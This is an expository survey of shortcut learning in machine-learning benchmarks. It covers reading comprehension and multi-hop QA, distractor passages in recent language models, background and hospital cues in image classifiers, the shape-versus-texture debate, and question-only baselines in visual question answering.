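Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, suspected that a simple rule could answer many SQuAD questions: choose a phrase of the right type that is close to important words from the question. For example, one question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building activity in many palaces and churches, then lists three buildings with their dates. Full understanding requires connecting the two sentences, but the rule leads to the answer without that step, because "when" asks for a date and the correct date is next to "St. Kazimierz Church". A fairly simple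 network they designed around this rule was competitive with much more complex systems.

This suggests that the rule is enough for a good score, but not that other models use it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested for this by adding a sentence to the passage that would mislead a model following such a rule. They made each sentence in four steps:

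1. Change the question so that it asks about something else, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list, in this case "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
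4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar, and have others reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The sentence goes at the end of the passage. It doesn't change the right answer, because it isn't about ABC or domestic distribution and the original text is intact. But it shares many words with the question and contains a wrong answer of the right type.

Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst case, since Jia and Liang tried up to five versions of the sentence on each question and kept the one that lowered the model's score most. When they instead added one version at random, the average was 46.6. People's F1 fell much less with a random version, from 92.6 to 89.2, so the sentences did not make the questions much harder for a careful reader.

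The errors are also consistent with the models matching words. In 96.6% of the failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. The models were more likely to still answer correctly when the question repeated an exact phrase from the original passage, which would help a word-matching model find the right sentence. Jia and Liang also checked 100 failures of one model by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could reasonably be said to answer the question.

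To check whether the models failed only because they had never seen such traps in training, Jia and Liang trained one of them, BiDAF, on passages with added sentences. Its F1 on the trap questions rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to take another shortcut, by ignoring the last sentence and rejecting the particular fake answers it had seen.

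### Removing the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the idea of the hypothesis-only baseline to five reading benchmarks. They either paired each passage with a random question or replaced the passage with unrelated text, then trained standard models on the altered data.

Two of the five are fill-in-the-blank tests like CNN. The Children's Book Test gives twenty sentences from a story, removes a word from the next sentence, and offers ten options for it. Who-did-What removes a person's name from a sentence in one news article, supplies a second article about the same events, and offers 3.5 options on average. The scores below are accuracies in percent, except SQuAD's, which are F1.

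| Benchmark | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

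For verbs and prepositions, the model did slightly better without the story. This is not very surprising, because the rest of a sentence often determines which preposition fits. On Who-did-What, a model that wasn't given the question still chose the right person about half the time. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorised facts about particular people, since this benchmark, unlike CNN, doesn't hide their names.

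The fifth benchmark, bAbI, consists of twenty sets of short artificial stories, with each set meant to test a different kind of reasoning. Models given only the passage scored above 50% on fourteen of the sets. On one set, the model scored 60% with the passage alone and 39% with both the passage and the question. On another, it scored 91% with the question alone and 93% with both.

SQuAD and CNN came out best, and Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed" task. But SQuAD's very low question-only score is partly a result of its format. Models answer by selecting a phrase from the passage, so to test them without the real passages, Kaushik and Lipton had to make substitutes by scattering the answers to several questions among random words.

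Yet Jia and Liang had already shown that SQuAD models were easy to mislead, and Chen and colleagues had found that most CNN questions could be answered from a single sentence. These findings are compatible, since matching words between a question and a passage requires both texts, just as detecting overlap between a premise and a hypothesis does.

### Two steps on paper, one in practice

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) wanted *HotpotQA* to contain questions that a system could not answer from a single sentence or paragraph. They define multi-hop reasoning as reasoning with information from more than one document. To answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", for example, a system first has to identify the singer as Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. They call Yorke the bridge entity.

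Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, usually connected by a link, and asked them to write questions that required both. The workers also wrote comparison questions, such as which of two basketball players had played for more teams. The researchers saw that some comparisons would need only one paragraph. For example, the article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC comes from the UK. Yang and colleagues therefore included yes-or-no questions, such as whether both bands come from the same country.

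They also set aside questions from workers who mostly wrote single-step ones, and limited the test sets to questions that a strong model had failed to answer confidently. By their own count, 92% of the development questions were multi-hop. In the distractor setting, a system receives the two necessary paragraphs, called gold paragraphs, and eight others that a search program chose because they share words with the question.

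In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) describe a question that shows how this can go wrong. It asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The intended solution has two steps:

1. The paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve says that it protects the habitat of bonobos.
2. The paragraph on the bonobo says that people formerly called it the pygmy chimpanzee.

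The search program chose the other eight paragraphs because they resembled the question, which contains the French words for "nature reserve". They therefore describe nature reserves, a national park, two small islands and a French commune known for its fossils. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it contains the words "formerly called". A reader who remembered only "former name of the animal" could find the answer without learning which animal lives in the reserve. If one of those eight paragraphs had described another animal with a former name, the reader would have needed to know which animal lives in the reserve.

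To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues built a model based on BERT that couldn't combine information from different paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and estimated how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then gave the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. The model scored 67.1 F1 on the validation set, while the best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.8 on the test set. When they cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.1.

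They then classified 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both steps. Another 35, like the bonobo question, might have needed both if the distractors had been better. A further 26 contained more information than was needed to answer them. One of these describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an industrialist and the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder. Eight were one-step questions, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

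This count seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' 92%, probably because the two measure different things. Yang and colleagues seem to have judged the reasoning that a question involves, and the bonobo question does involve two steps. Min and colleagues judged whether someone with those ten paragraphs would have to take both steps. Their count is more relevant to interpreting a score in this setting, but it covers only bridge questions. On comparison questions that really required both paragraphs, the single-paragraph model did no better than chance.

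Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence separately and had only to pick one containing the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, where a random choice would get 5.4%, and on 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset. One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is meant to connect the family to the Oberoi Group and then the group to Delhi, but the sentence that mentions Delhi also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office". Picking the sentence is easier than giving the answer, and Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their test may overstate what a one-step model could do on HotpotQA, since some sentences contain several plausible answers.

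WikiHop also gives a list of possible answers, which makes it even easier. A model that saw only the question and the options got 59.7%, within about five points of the best published system in the comparison. On a version of HotpotQA turned into a multiple-choice test with ten options, a model without the passages got 68.0% and one with them got 70.0%. The wrong options were random names from the passages, so more carefully chosen ones might have made the test harder.

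Both studies show that a one-step solution was often available, but more complex models might still have been taking both steps. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) tested this by splitting HotpotQA questions into their parts. Several leading multi-hop models failed on many of the parts even when they had answered the whole question correctly, as one would expect if they often skipped a step.

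### Don't people do this too?

People also skim and look for a name when a question begins with "who". Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions without one of the two gold paragraphs. The students scored 82.1 F1, compared with 87.4 for another group that had all ten paragraphs. If a question asks for an animal and the answer is certain to be in the text, looking for the only animal is a sensible way to find it. It may therefore seem unfair to say that a model hasn't really read the text because it does the same.

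This is a good defence of the strategy, but the dispute is about what the score measures. Hermann and colleagues said their datasets measured comprehension, and Yang and colleagues said theirs required multi-hop reasoning. If people can also answer the questions without using the ability a benchmark is meant to test, the benchmark doesn't measure that ability in people either. Designers of reading tests for people share this concern. *Readability Research* (2021) notes that practised students can answer formulaic questions without knowing the subject, and describes removing questions that pilot readers could answer without the passage.

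In Jia and Liang's tests, adding a random distracting sentence to the passage lowered human readers' scores by 3.4 points and the sixteen models' scores by almost 29 on average. People who skim can usually also read closely when they need to, but the models seem to have had little ability beyond skimming.

Question writers can also defeat simple matching. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) used 800 questions adapted from RACE, a collection of English reading questions for Chinese high-school students. A rule that compared word meanings in the passage with those in each of the four options got 27.3% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. BERT and two similar models averaged 73% after training on the task. They must have used more than that rule, although they may still have relied on subtler cues.

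### Irrelevant text and current language models

The models in these studies are several generations old, and today's language models can do far more with a text. But in work from 2026, they still have trouble with distracting passages. This matters in ordinary use because many systems answer from documents that a search program retrieves, and some of those documents will be irrelevant.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with distractors that included random documents, unrelated chat history and passages chosen to be misleading. When distractors resembled the question more closely, the models reasoned longer but answered less accurately. Training helped somewhat, and a method called RARE led to less reasoning about the distractors and higher accuracy than training that rewarded only correct answers.

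Even a few distractors can do much of the damage. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), the experimenters kept the total length of the text fixed and varied *p*, the share of the distracting passages that were hard ones. If A(*p*) is the model's accuracy, the share of the total loss that comes from the first tenth of the hard distractors is

[A(0) − A(0.1)] / [A(0) − A(1)]

This ratio would be 0.1 if each hard distractor reduced accuracy equally. In an invented example, if accuracy is 80% with no hard distractors, 70% at *p* = 0.1 and 60% when all are hard, the ratio is 10/20, or 0.5. The experimenters found disproportionate losses from the first hard distractors across models and datasets, though in some cases the first tenth caused no further loss. Removing most of the misleading passages from a search system's results might therefore improve accuracy less than its developers expected.

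*NanoKnow* (2026) found the same weakness in nanochat, a small language model. When the relevant passage was furthest from the question, nanochat's accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, fell from 44.7% with one distractor to 37.8% with four. With only an irrelevant passage, it did 3.2 points worse than with no passage. Results from such a small model are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. The newest of these three studies dates from May 2026, so none covers later models.

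These results also don't show that current models rely on matching words the way the SQuAD models did. A passage that closely resembles the question makes the task harder for any reader, and a long text gives a model more to search through. Jia and Liang could separate difficulty from shallow reading because they gave people the same altered passages. Giving people the same long documents would show how much of the remaining loss a careful reader would avoid.

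## Texture, background and hospital markings as cues in images

Photographs can contain cues that predict the label but aren't part of the object or disease. Farmers keep cows in fields, anglers hold up the fish they catch, and hospitals mark their X-rays differently. The cues that crowd workers leave in sentences exist mainly in the dataset, but many photographic cues also hold outside it, so a model that relies on them may do well until someone uses it in a new place.

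### Cows on beaches and animals at new cameras

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) describe a commercial image-labelling service that recognised a cow in a mountain pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top labels included water and beach but not cow. To measure the effect of background, they used camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wild animals. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, so a network can learn which animals usually appear there.

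A classifier trained on animal pictures from cameras at some locations got 19% wrong on new pictures from those locations and 41% wrong on pictures from other locations. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the background, cut the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. The remaining gap may come from differences in lighting, distance and camera angle, or from the background that a rectangular crop keeps.

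Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated object and background more cleanly by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and vehicles. Networks given only the backgrounds did much better than the 11% expected from guessing. Choosing the most misleading background for each object made a network answer wrongly up to 87.5% of the time, even for objects it recognised on their own. This is a worst case, like the most damaging sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD passages. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

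People seem to get less information from backgrounds than networks do. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) cites earlier work in which networks were far better than people at classifying ImageNet pictures with the object removed. Some use of the background is sensible, since a blurred shape at sea is more likely to be a boat than a car. It becomes a shortcut when a model relies more on the background than on a clearly visible object.

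### Which hospital took the X-ray

In medical images, the cue can come from the institution where the image was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They then tested it on other X-rays from the same two institutions (an internal test) and on X-rays from Indiana (an external test).

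The network's AUC was 0.931 on the internal test and 0.815 on the Indiana test. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

Part of the internal score was available without looking at anyone's lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Consider a rule that gives every Mount Sinai image one high score and every NIH image one low score. If *a* is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, *b* is the share of other images that come from there, and ties count as half, then

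AUC = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

Zech and colleagues could predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861 just by sorting their test images by hospital, because Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others. A network could easily learn this rule, since one that they trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. It picked up, among other things, the small metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right.

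The lower score in Indiana is weak evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, because Indiana's patients and equipment may have differed in other ways and its data included only about forty images with pneumonia. But Zech and colleagues also built training sets that varied the difference in pneumonia rates between two hospitals. A large difference raised the internal score and lowered the external one, as expected if the network was learning to recognise the hospital.

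Some of these cues carry medical information. Staff use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, so signs of a portable scanner predict serious illness. But the doctor who ordered the scan already knows how ill the patient is and wants to learn about the lungs.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The networks they studied were trained on public collections in which nearly all the COVID-positive images came from one source and nearly all the negative ones from another. In the formula above, *a* is then close to 1 and *b* close to 0, so a network can get an almost perfect score by recognising the source. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on internal tests and below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Using several methods, DeGrave and colleagues found that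 the networks responded to features including text markers at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders.

### Recognising a picture from its pieces

The object itself can also contain cues that are easier to use than the intended ones. Many researchers assumed that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network could classify images without the last step.

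They modified ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network from 2015, so that it could see only small square patches of an image. The resulting BagNet works as follows:

1. It takes patches of a fixed size from all over the picture and describes each with 2,048 numbers.
2. For each patch, it calculates a score for every ImageNet category.
3. It averages each category's scores over all the patches and picks the category with the highest average.

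Because an average doesn't depend on order, the network has no information about how the patches fit together. An image of five separate wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would.

ImageNet pictures are usually scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right category among its top five answers 87.6% of the time, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A BagNet using 17 by 17 patches got 80.5%, as good as AlexNet, the network whose 2012 results made deep learning popular in computer vision.

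Brendel and Bethge could see which patches gave the most evidence for a category. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people photograph the fish while holding it up as a trophy. Letters were the main evidence for the book jacket category, so the network also classified text on T-shirts and websites as book jackets. But it made little use of backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer, so the cues in small patches were largely on or near the objects.

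A BagNet's score shows that ImageNet doesn't require whole shapes, but other networks might use them anyway. Brendel and Bethge argue that ordinary networks work much like BagNets. When they scrambled pictures but kept the local patterns, the accuracy of VGG-16, a network from 2014, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize. VGG-16 also responded to distant parts of a picture almost independently. Deeper and more accurate networks did so less, so the comparison with BagNets is less convincing for them.

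### A cat with an elephant's skin

To see whether a network follows shape or texture when it has both, researchers need pictures in which the two disagree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tried removing texture by using black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these images, but the errors could have come from unfamiliarity, because the images looked very different from the photographs the networks had trained on.

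The researchers therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object class with the texture of another. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Elephant textures were close-ups of skin, and bottle textures were pictures full of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. Then they used style transfer, a method that redraws one picture with the local patterns of another, to produce 1,280 combinations.

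Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture, and said that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. For each of them, Geirhos and colleagues calculated

shape bias = shape / (shape + texture)

where "shape" is the number of answers that match the shape's category and "texture" the number that match the texture's category. The calculation leaves out answers that match neither.

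| | Shape bias | Texture bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Shown a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50 answered "Indian elephant", and none of its top three answers was a cat.

The researchers then tested whether the training pictures caused the preference for texture. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-five accuracy of only 10% on these stylised pictures, compared with 70% on the originals. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised pictures reached 79%, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture could therefore learn to rely on shape when texture was uninformative.

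This network was also more accurate on pictures with noise, low contrast and most other distortions, even though it hadn't trained on them, but it was worse on blurred pictures. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its top answer was right 60.2% of the time instead of 76.1%. When the researchers trained on both kinds of picture and then trained further on ordinary ones, accuracy rose to 76.7%. The resulting network was also a better starting point for locating objects in pictures.

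### What cropping and blurring do to the preference

Because stylised pictures are very artificial, Hermann and colleagues asked whether more ordinary changes would have a similar effect. They also tested whether shape is inherently hard for convolutional networks to learn. One test used large letters made up of many copies of a small letter, which psychologists had long used to study human perception. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so shape was not especially hard for them.

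Hermann and colleagues favoured the training data as the explanation, including how researchers alter pictures before training. Random cropping, a standard practice, cuts out a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. This adds variety to the training data, but a small crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann's team used the centre of each picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Shape bias also rose in the other three networks they tested.

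They then added colour distortion, blur and noise to half of the training pictures and required crops to cover at least 64% of the picture, and the effects of these changes added up.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
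| With blur and noise as well | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| With larger crops as well | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| With more frequent changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

When the last network's decisions matched either the shape or the texture, most matched the shape. It recognised 30.5% of sketches correctly, compared with 22.4% for the standard network, but its accuracy on ImageNet was 5.5 points lower. A developer who chose between these networks by ImageNet accuracy would have picked one that relied more on texture than on shape.

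Changes to the architecture mattered less. A version of ResNet-50 that replaced convolution with attention, which weighs nearby positions by their content, had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the convolutional version's 23.2%. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 20.3%.

Hermann and colleagues also found that texture-biased networks contain information about shape that has little effect on their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of an ordinary ResNet-50 to name the shape in a cue-conflict image. Using activity from a late layer, the classifier was right 66% of the time, although the network's own answers seldom matched the shape.

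### Taking one cue away at a time

Seven years later, the cue-conflict test was still the usual way to measure texture bias. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued that the test's design favours texture in networks and shape in people. They described three faults. First, the texture pictures also contain colour and pieces of shape. A texture made of bottles, for example, is full of bottle outlines. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, so a network that adds up local evidence gets far more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's. Third, people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to match outlines.

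They also object to using images in which shape and texture conflict to infer which cue a network relies on. A network might classify such an image by its texture because the texture is more prominent, yet still rely mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. They therefore altered photographs to weaken one cue and measured how much accuracy remained.

To disrupt shape, the researchers cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, which they call global shape. A six-by-six grid also breaks up local shape, meaning parts such as eyes and wheels. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, and this time people chose from a list of names. The scores below are the percentages of original accuracy that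 remained.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

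The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was removed but only 28% when local shape was removed, compared with 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With modern training, the same architecture kept more than twice as much of its accuracy without local shape, which agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that training matters more than architecture. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, was closest to people. However, EfficientNet lost even more accuracy than the standard ResNet-50.

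The 80% and 28% figures are harder to compare because the two changes differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle leaves only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges not found in natural photographs, which could cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither method removes a cue completely and that both can introduce artifacts.

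Two other choices affect the numbers. The researchers selected most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was very confident about them, so the test leaves out the more difficult ones. They also counted a network's answer only if it gave the category a probability above 0.5, a threshold they did not apply to people. When they accepted the network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50's scores rose from 28% to 36% and from 80% to 84%, but the order stayed the same.

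Texture mattered more when the categories were finer, plausibly because distinguishing a hundred or so dog breeds requires more attention to fur than telling a dog from a truck. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy under the filter and 24% under the shuffle.

Removing a cue shows how well a model performs without it, not how much the model relies on it when it is available. If a network can recognise a cat equally well by its outline or its fur, removing either one will barely lower its accuracy, and the test will suggest that it relies on neither. The modern networks may do well whichever cue is removed because they can use more of the remaining cues. The cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when both are present, so a network could favour texture in that test and still depend on local shape in the removal test.

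### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each cue-conflict image. Participants got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. In one image, a keyboard's outline has disappeared under elephant skin, and in others the texture is unrecognisable. Geirhos and colleagues had already mentioned in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

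In many cases, therefore, people probably couldn't tell what the texture was, so their 95.9% shape bias doesn't simply reflect a choice between two visible cues. Networks had more trouble with shape. Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 matched the texture in 48.4% of the images and the shape in only 11.7%. The clear difference between people and networks on these images is partly in what they can recognise, not only in which cue they favour.

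The formula doesn't show this because it counts only the answers that match one of the two cues. Kim and colleagues compare a model that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right with one that gets 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8, since 8/(8 + 2) = 80/(80 + 20), though the second recognises each cue ten times as often.

Shape bias can therefore rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. For example, Hermann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated, then trained only its final stage to name objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on object names throughout. But the share of answers matching the shape was almost the same, at 14.2% for the first network and 13.5% for the second. Shape bias was higher in the first because only 29.8% of its answers matched the texture, compared with 48.2%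 in the second. By contrast, training that included colour distortion, blur and noise more than tripled the matches with shape.

Kim and colleagues also object that the test limits the choice of answers. A network trained on ImageNet has 1,000 possible answers, but the test counts only the highest-ranked answer among its 16 categories. If a network ranks rabbit first and cat second, its answer can be scored as cat. When all 1,000 answers were allowed, the convolutional networks they tested named the shape's category in only 4% of images on average, and the texture's in 21%.

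Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows the two cues separately. The shape images are white outlines on black, from ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses. The texture images are rearranged patches from ten categories with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs. For *N* images of one kind, a network's sensitivity to that cue is

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the position of the right category in the network's full ranking for image *i*. A right answer in first place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2 and in hundredth place as 1/100. The results for several networks differ considerably from their shape bias on the cue-conflict images.

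| Network | Shape bias, cue-conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| VGG-11 | 11% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-152 | 29% | 0.64 | 0.52 |

BagNets can't detect whole shapes, so a working measure should give them low shape sensitivity, and this one does. It finds that ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture and that ResNet-152 is more sensitive to shape, although the old test rates both networks as strongly biased toward texture.

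Kim and colleagues agree with Burgert and colleagues that an ordinary ResNet-50 does not rely strongly on texture, but they criticise the study's method. They say the method doesn't fully account for low-level texture cues and still depends on ratios. The smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, which supports the first criticism. The second seems weaker. Burgert and colleagues divide accuracy on altered pictures by accuracy on the originals, but they report each cue separately and give the original accuracies, so their ratio hides much less information than shape bias does.

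They also checked whether each test detects the effects of training methods that should make networks rely more on shape. REFINED-BIAS showed a shift towards shape for all four groups of such methods. Burgert and colleagues' test did not, and for networks trained on pictures with conflicting cues it showed either no shift or a shift towards texture. This counts against that test only if the training had the expected effect, which the tests are partly meant to determine. The group trained on conflicting cues also contained only three networks.

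REFINED-BIAS can't show which cue a model follows when one object has both, because its shape and texture images come from different categories. The balance it measures between shape and texture may also depend on the categories chosen. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive categories, none of the four groups showed a statistically significant shift towards shape. The benchmark's white outlines on black are also the kind of unfamiliar picture that Geirhos and colleagues designed their test to avoid.

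### How much of the texture claim remains

No one disputes the cue-conflict result, in which the networks of 2018 usually gave the category of the texture and people gave that of the shape. But the general conclusion that networks trained on ImageNet recognise ordinary objects mainly by texture no longer holds. Two later tests, with different methods and different weaknesses, did not find a strong reliance on texture in a standard ResNet-50. The claim still looks reasonable for some older networks, such as VGG-11.

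Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count as texture any region whose local patterns repeat across it, including a picture full of bottles. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises such a picture by the neck of a single bottle is therefore using texture by the first definition and shape by the second. Both studies are compatible with the narrower claim that these networks depend heavily on local detail and can often classify images without the overall outline. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the outline was broken up, and BagNets have no access to the overall outline.

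People and networks also still differ, though less than before. On REFINED-BIAS, people named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. For the eleven convolutional networks other than BagNets, average sensitivity was 0.56 to shape and 0.60 to texture. Accuracy and sensitivity are different measures, but people did better on shape, while the networks were on average slightly more sensitive to texture. Recent models are closer to people. In Burgert and colleagues' test, CLIP kept as much accuracy as people did without local shape, and Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in both families of large vision models they examined.

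Geirhos and colleagues' explanation has held up better than their measurement. They blamed the training data, and Hermann and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues both found that the same architecture behaves very differently after different training. Their claim that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy is less secure. Kim and colleagues tested the network whose accuracy on ordinary ImageNet had improved after training on stylised and then ordinary pictures. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict test was 23%, hardly above the 22% of a standard ResNet-50. Its shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS was higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.56, so it may have become better at recognising shapes without relying on them much more when shape and texture conflict.

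A network can rely heavily on texture without taking a shortcut. Burgert and colleagues also trained networks on aerial photographs, where texture mattered more than it did for everyday objects, and on medical images, where colour often mattered most. Farmland has no standard outline, and pathologists stain tissue to make its colours informative. An expert would also use these cues, but not a metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

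## Questions answered with the image or the question removed

When a benchmark pairs a picture with a question, a model can sometimes get the answer from the question alone. Researchers noticed this in 2015 in the first large benchmark of this kind, and rebuilt the benchmark to prevent it. In 2024 and 2026, researchers found the same problem in tests written for much stronger models.

### Guessing from the question

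In visual question answering, a system gets a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color are her eyes?" In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected three questions for each of 204,721 photographs. They asked crowd workers to stump an imaginary robot that could name everything in the scene, and to write only questions that required the picture to answer. Ten other workers then answered each question. A system's answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten gave it, and partial credit if one or two did.

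The scores below are percentages. The model combined a network that read the question with one that processed the picture.

| | All questions | Yes or no | Numbers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 29.7 | 70.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Model, question only | 50.4 | 78.4 | 34.7 | 30.0 |
| Model, question and picture | 57.8 | 80.5 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| People, question only | 40.8 | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
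| People, question and picture | 83.3 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 |

The picture raised people's accuracy by over 42 points and the model's by about 7. On yes-or-no questions, it added only 2 points to the model's score.

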